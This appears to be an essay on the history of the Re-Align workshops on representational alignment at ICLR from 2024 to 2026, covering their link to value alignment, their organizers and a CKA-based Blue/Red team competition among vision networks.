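In the 2023 version of the position paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write down a function for a model's values, so researchers usually judge value alignment by what a model does. But good behavior in a test doesn't show that the model will behave well elsewhere. Vision networks, for instance, can classify photographs much as people do while relying on very different features. If such a difference shows up in a model's representations, researchers might notice the problem before it affects the model's behavior.

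Muttenthaler and colleagues also mention "representation engineering", a 2023 approach in which researchers look for dimensions of a model's representations that are related to behavior such as honesty, then alter the representations along those dimensions to change how the model behaves. The group takes this as a hint that making a model's representations more human-like could help with value alignment. They leave open whether similar representations could ever guarantee value alignment, and when matching behavior would be enough.

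In their short paper on why human-like representations matter, Sucholutsky and Griffiths make a stronger claim, that representational alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment. The paper has one section on how to study representational alignment and another on why, so it may follow the CHAI talk of 2023, although they finished it later. Sucholutsky's CV also lists *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, a paper with Sunayana Rane, Mark Ho and Griffiths whose title makes a similar claim about concepts.

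The idea is that an observer can infer people's values from their choices only if it knows how they understand the situation. Suppose a museum visitor stands for an hour beside an empty chair because she thinks it is an exhibit. A robot that sees an ordinary chair might wrongly conclude that she prefers standing, even though it observed her behavior correctly. Watching her for another hour would not correct the mistake.

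This is hard to reconcile with the position paper, where Sucholutsky and his co-authors write that representational alignment is not a prerequisite for aligned outputs. A system could, in principle, make all the choices people would want and still encode the world quite differently from them. Grant's later work on linear networks also suggests this.

Both claims can be true if "prerequisite" refers to learning. A system that has to learn people's values from a limited number of their choices will probably get them wrong if its concepts differ from theirs, as the robot did. This claim is narrower than "prerequisite" suggests, and the case for it depends on how the system acquires its values. Shared concepts would not be enough either, because a con artist can fully understand what a victim cares about.

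Muttenthaler and colleagues also list some risks. A model with more human-like representations might produce text or images that are harder to recognize as machine-made. Its designers would also have to decide which people it should resemble, and might build in those people's biases without noticing that they had made a choice.

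## Why ICLR, the first workshop in 2024 and the change of organizers

The founding organizers do not seem to have said publicly why they took their workshop to ICLR. They gave no reason on the workshop's ICLR page or in the call for participation. They may have given one in the proposal they submitted to the conference in autumn 2023, and the rest of the evidence is circumstantial.

### What made ICLR a likely host

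ICLR's obvious attraction is its subject, how machines learn representations. The founders opened their description of the workshop with a question for the conference's attendees: "What makes a good representation?" They then argued that machine-learning researchers already compare AI systems with people when they test a system's behavior, inspect its representations or study the assumptions built into it. If the founders had mainly wanted to attract neuroscientists, they would probably have started with the brain.

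The founders' plans also closely matched what ICLR wanted from workshops. In its call for workshops, ICLR listed neuroscience among the possible applications and said that good workshops had helped to "explicitly contrast competing frameworks" and should include some community building. This match is weak evidence of why the founders chose ICLR, because applicants tend to describe their workshops in terms that suit the call.

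Timing may have mattered too. ICLR opened workshop applications on 7 September 2023 and set a deadline of 20 October, which it later extended to 27 October. The founders and their co-authors posted the position paper on 18 October, two days before the original deadline. A finished paper with thirty authors would have strengthened a proposal, and the founders did build the workshop around it, though the dates could be a coincidence. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, was no longer an option for 2023. One of its workshops, UniReps (2023), had a paper deadline of 4 October.

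Members of the group also helped organize ICLR itself. According to ICLR's *Organizing Committee* page, Grant was one of two diversity, equity and inclusion chairs of the 2024 conference, and the general chair was Been Kim of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the position paper. Grant was diversity chair again in 2025, and ICLR lists her as a financial and participation chair for 2026. These roles make it more likely that the group considered ICLR early, but they don't show that Re-Align received special treatment. Five other people chaired the workshop selection, and none of them had co-written the position paper.

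Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) report in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024* that they received 103 proposals and accepted 20, as many as the rooms in Vienna allowed. They relied mainly on reviewers' rankings, but also wanted multidisciplinary workshops that would "broaden the ICLR community" and teams that mixed institutions and levels of seniority. Re-Align covered three fields and had five organizers from five institutions, which probably helped.

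Later figures suggest that the subject had an audience at the conference. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* (2026), the abstract for that year's workshop, reports 303 papers on related topics among the submissions to ICLR 2024, 443 for 2025 and 688 for 2026, increases of 46 and then 55 percent. The organizers made these counts themselves, and the abstract doesn't explain which papers qualified. ICLR was also growing quickly, so the subject's share of submissions may not have risen. There is no sign that the founders had made such a count when they applied in 2023.

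### The fields already had places to meet

The three fields already had places to meet when the founders started Re-Align. The Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) had brought them together since 2017. NeurIPS had also hosted workshops on Shared Visual Representations in Human and Machine Intelligence (SVRHM), a series that began in 2019.

Re-Align's closest rival was UniReps, short for "Unifying Representations in Neural Models". Its organizers wanted machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists to work together, and their list of topics included representational alignment, RSA and similarity measures for networks. UniReps first met in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, five months before the Re-Align workshop in Vienna, but Re-Align's founders had already applied to ICLR by then.

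UniReps concentrated on why separate systems develop similar representations when they receive similar inputs, and on how engineers can use that similarity, for example to merge two trained networks or "stitch" the early layers of one to the later layers of another. Re-Align's founders said in their call for participation that they would generally focus on comparing models with people, though they also welcomed comparisons between models. They also asked about the consequences of representational alignment, including its connection to value alignment. A researcher with a paper comparing two vision networks could reasonably have sent it to either workshop.

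Relations between the two seem to have been friendly. The Lamarr Institute's *Workshop at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) lists Grant as a speaker when UniReps met again that December, in Vancouver.

The founders wrote that the fields lacked a shared framework, but never claimed that they lacked a venue. People can meet every year without agreeing on a framework. CCN may even have been a reason to hold the workshop elsewhere. A workshop at CCN would mostly have reached people who already compared brains with models, while ICLR attracted many machine-learning researchers who had never attended a neuroscience conference. This explanation is an inference, though it would fit the position paper's complaint that the fields learn too little from one another.

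### The workshop in Vienna

Re-Align ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in the Lehar 2 room. The founders asked in their abstract on ICLR's schedule whether systems with different representations can still behave the same way. Grant later studied this question in linear networks.

The five invited speakers covered all three fields. SueYeon Chung of New York University works in computational neuroscience, and Bradley Love of UCL works in cognitive science. Simon Kornblith, who helped develop CKA, had moved from Google to Anthropic. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind works between cognitive science and machine learning, and Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems compares language models with recordings of human brain activity.

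Measurement was prominent in the program. According to ICLR's *Morning Panel* (2024), the first panel was on the "what, why and how of measuring representational alignment". Love moderated the discussion between Kornblith and two computational neuroscientists, Sarah Harvey and Jenelle Feather. The afternoon panelists were Lampinen, Toneva, Chung, Been Kim, Aran Nayebi and Klaus Greff.

Going by the author list in ML Anthology's *Grant, Erin*, six of the ten people the founders chose for the two panels had co-written the position paper. This suited a workshop meant to expand the paper, because the people who would revise it were there. It also meant that much of the panel discussion was among people who had already endorsed the paper's framework.

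The contributed papers brought in many more outsiders. *First Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re-Align)*, by Grant, Sucholutsky and colleagues, lists at least 36 of them. The source file for the workshop's website (Re-Align, 2024) names 99 reviewers, a large number for a one-day event. They included established researchers, such as Love and Lampinen, and three people who would soon help run the series.

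EY, the accounting and consulting firm, was the only sponsor named on the website. According to ICLR's *Check-in* notice for the workshop, EY paid for a lunch away from the conference for speakers and authors with accepted papers. There is no indication that EY influenced the program.

### Who organized Re-Align after 2024

The team changed before each of the next two ICLR workshops. *Second Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re²-Align)* lists six organizers for the 2025 workshop in Singapore. Hermann and Achterberg had left, and Brian Cheung of MIT, Dota Tianai Dong of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and Siddharth Suresh of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had joined. ICLR lists eight organizers for the 2026 workshop in Rio de Janeiro. Muttenthaler was no longer among them, and Badr AlKhamissi, Stephanie Fu and Kushin Mukherjee had joined.

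| Organizer | 2024, Vienna | 2025, Singapore | 2026, Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilia Sucholutsky | yes | yes | yes |
| Erin Grant | yes | yes | yes |
| Lukas Muttenthaler | yes | yes | – |
| Katherine Hermann | yes | – | – |
| Jascha Achterberg | yes | – | – |
| Brian Cheung | – | yes | yes |
| Dota Tianai Dong | – | yes | yes |
| Siddharth Suresh | – | yes | yes |
| Badr AlKhamissi | – | – | yes |
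| Stephanie Fu | – | – | yes |
| Kushin Mukherjee | – | – | yes |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 8 |

By 2026, Sucholutsky and Grant were the only founders left on the team. Newer organizers also helped open the workshops. Dong opened the 2025 workshop with Grant, and ICLR's *Opening remarks* (2026) lists AlKhamissi, Grant and Dong as opening the next one on 27 April 2026.

Most of the newcomers had taken part in the Vienna workshop. Dong, Suresh and Fu had reviewed papers for it, and Suresh and Mukherjee had co-authored two papers presented there. Cheung and AlKhamissi are not on the list of reviewers or among the authors in the program.

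ICLR's rules explain some of this turnover. In *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, Dieng, Oala and colleagues told applicants that a workshop in a series should include organizers "who have not organized in the past". This gave the team a reason to recruit, but one newcomer would have been enough, and nobody had to leave. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues repeated the rule and limited each proposal to eight organizers. The six members of the 2025 team and the three newcomers would have made nine, so someone had to leave or the team had to recruit fewer people.

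The limit doesn't explain why Muttenthaler was the one who left. His move into industry after his doctorate may have given him less time, but neither he nor Hermann nor Achterberg seems to have given a public reason. There is no evidence of a falling-out, and all three remained authors of the position paper.

The second workshop was called "Re²-Align" and the 2026 one "Re⁴-Align", although the organizers described the 2026 workshop on the website for Re-Align (2026) as the third edition at ICLR. Re³-Align, held between them at CCN in Amsterdam on 14 August 2025, was a hackathon, where participants work on a problem together, rather than a workshop with contributed papers. It had the same six organizers as the Singapore workshop and lasted less than two hours.

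### The dispute over measures

The hackathon grew out of a disagreement about how to measure the similarity of representations. On the website for Re-Align (2025), the second team wrote that there had been "numerous debates" about this since the first workshop, and "little consensus" on which measure was best. They cited four papers from 2024, including one by Cloos and colleagues. The team hoped that working on the same problems would give researchers a common language and make their results easier to reproduce. They may also have had a practical motive, since ICLR's chairs judged proposals partly on how they differed from earlier workshops.

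Cheung, Dong and colleagues organized the Amsterdam event, described in *Representational Alignment (Re³-Align Collaborative Hackathon)* (2025), around the older question of whether intelligent systems tend to form the same representations or different ones. Participants chose to join either Blue Teams, which looked for varied models whose representations agreed, or Red Teams, which looked for differences between models similar enough that one would expect them to agree. The organizers supplied code for extracting and comparing models' activations.

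For 2026 the organizers turned this into a competition with a leaderboard. Under the rules of Re-Align (2026), a Blue Team had to choose the 20 most closely aligned models from a prepared collection of vision networks, and a Red Team had to choose 1,000 photographs on which the networks' representations differed as much as possible. The organizers scored both teams using CKA.

The response was modest. Re-Align received seven submissions, with 81 attempts by the Blue side and 90 by the Red, and accepted five reports. The winning Blue entry treated the task as a problem about graphs. Each model is a point, and the line between models *i* and *j* has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, their similarity. The task is then to find a set *S* of 20 points with the largest possible total

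Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, over all pairs *i* < *j* in *S*.

Even a collection of 100 models would contain about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20, far too many to try, so the entrants used an optimization method to search for a good one. They found that small convolutional networks, which scan an image piece by piece with filters, agreed more closely than vision transformers, a newer design.

The high scores are weak evidence that different systems converge on the same representations. In Amsterdam, Blue Teams had to find agreement among varied models, but the 2026 rules required only the most aligned ones, so a team could do well by choosing networks that were already similar. The scores may mostly reflect the networks' shared design.

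The winning Red entry lowered CKA scores by restricting the range of categories in the photographs. When photographs come from many categories, the differences between categories account for most of the score, so two networks that both separate dogs from cars will look well aligned even if they arrange the individual dogs differently. Restricting the range removed much of this agreement. As in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' comparison of monkeys and humans, the choice of pictures affected how similar the systems appeared.

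The competition could not settle which measure researchers should use, because the organizers had to pick one to rank the entries. They picked CKA, despite the weakness that Cloos and colleagues had reported. Still, the Red entry gives researchers a practical reason to test whether a CKA score holds up within categories before drawing strong conclusions from it.

For the rest of the 2026 program, the organizers moved from measuring alignment to using it. One theme was neural control, which means changing a system's representations to change its behavior. The organizers connected this with building "safer, steerable models" and with neuroscientists' efforts to learn what particular patterns of brain activity cause. The other theme was downstream behavior, including whether researchers can influence when and how a model applies what it knows.

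The organizers do not appear to have announced a 2027 edition by early December 2026. It may be too soon, since ICLR was due to notify successful applicants on 2 December for the 2025 workshops and on 1 December for the 2026 workshops.
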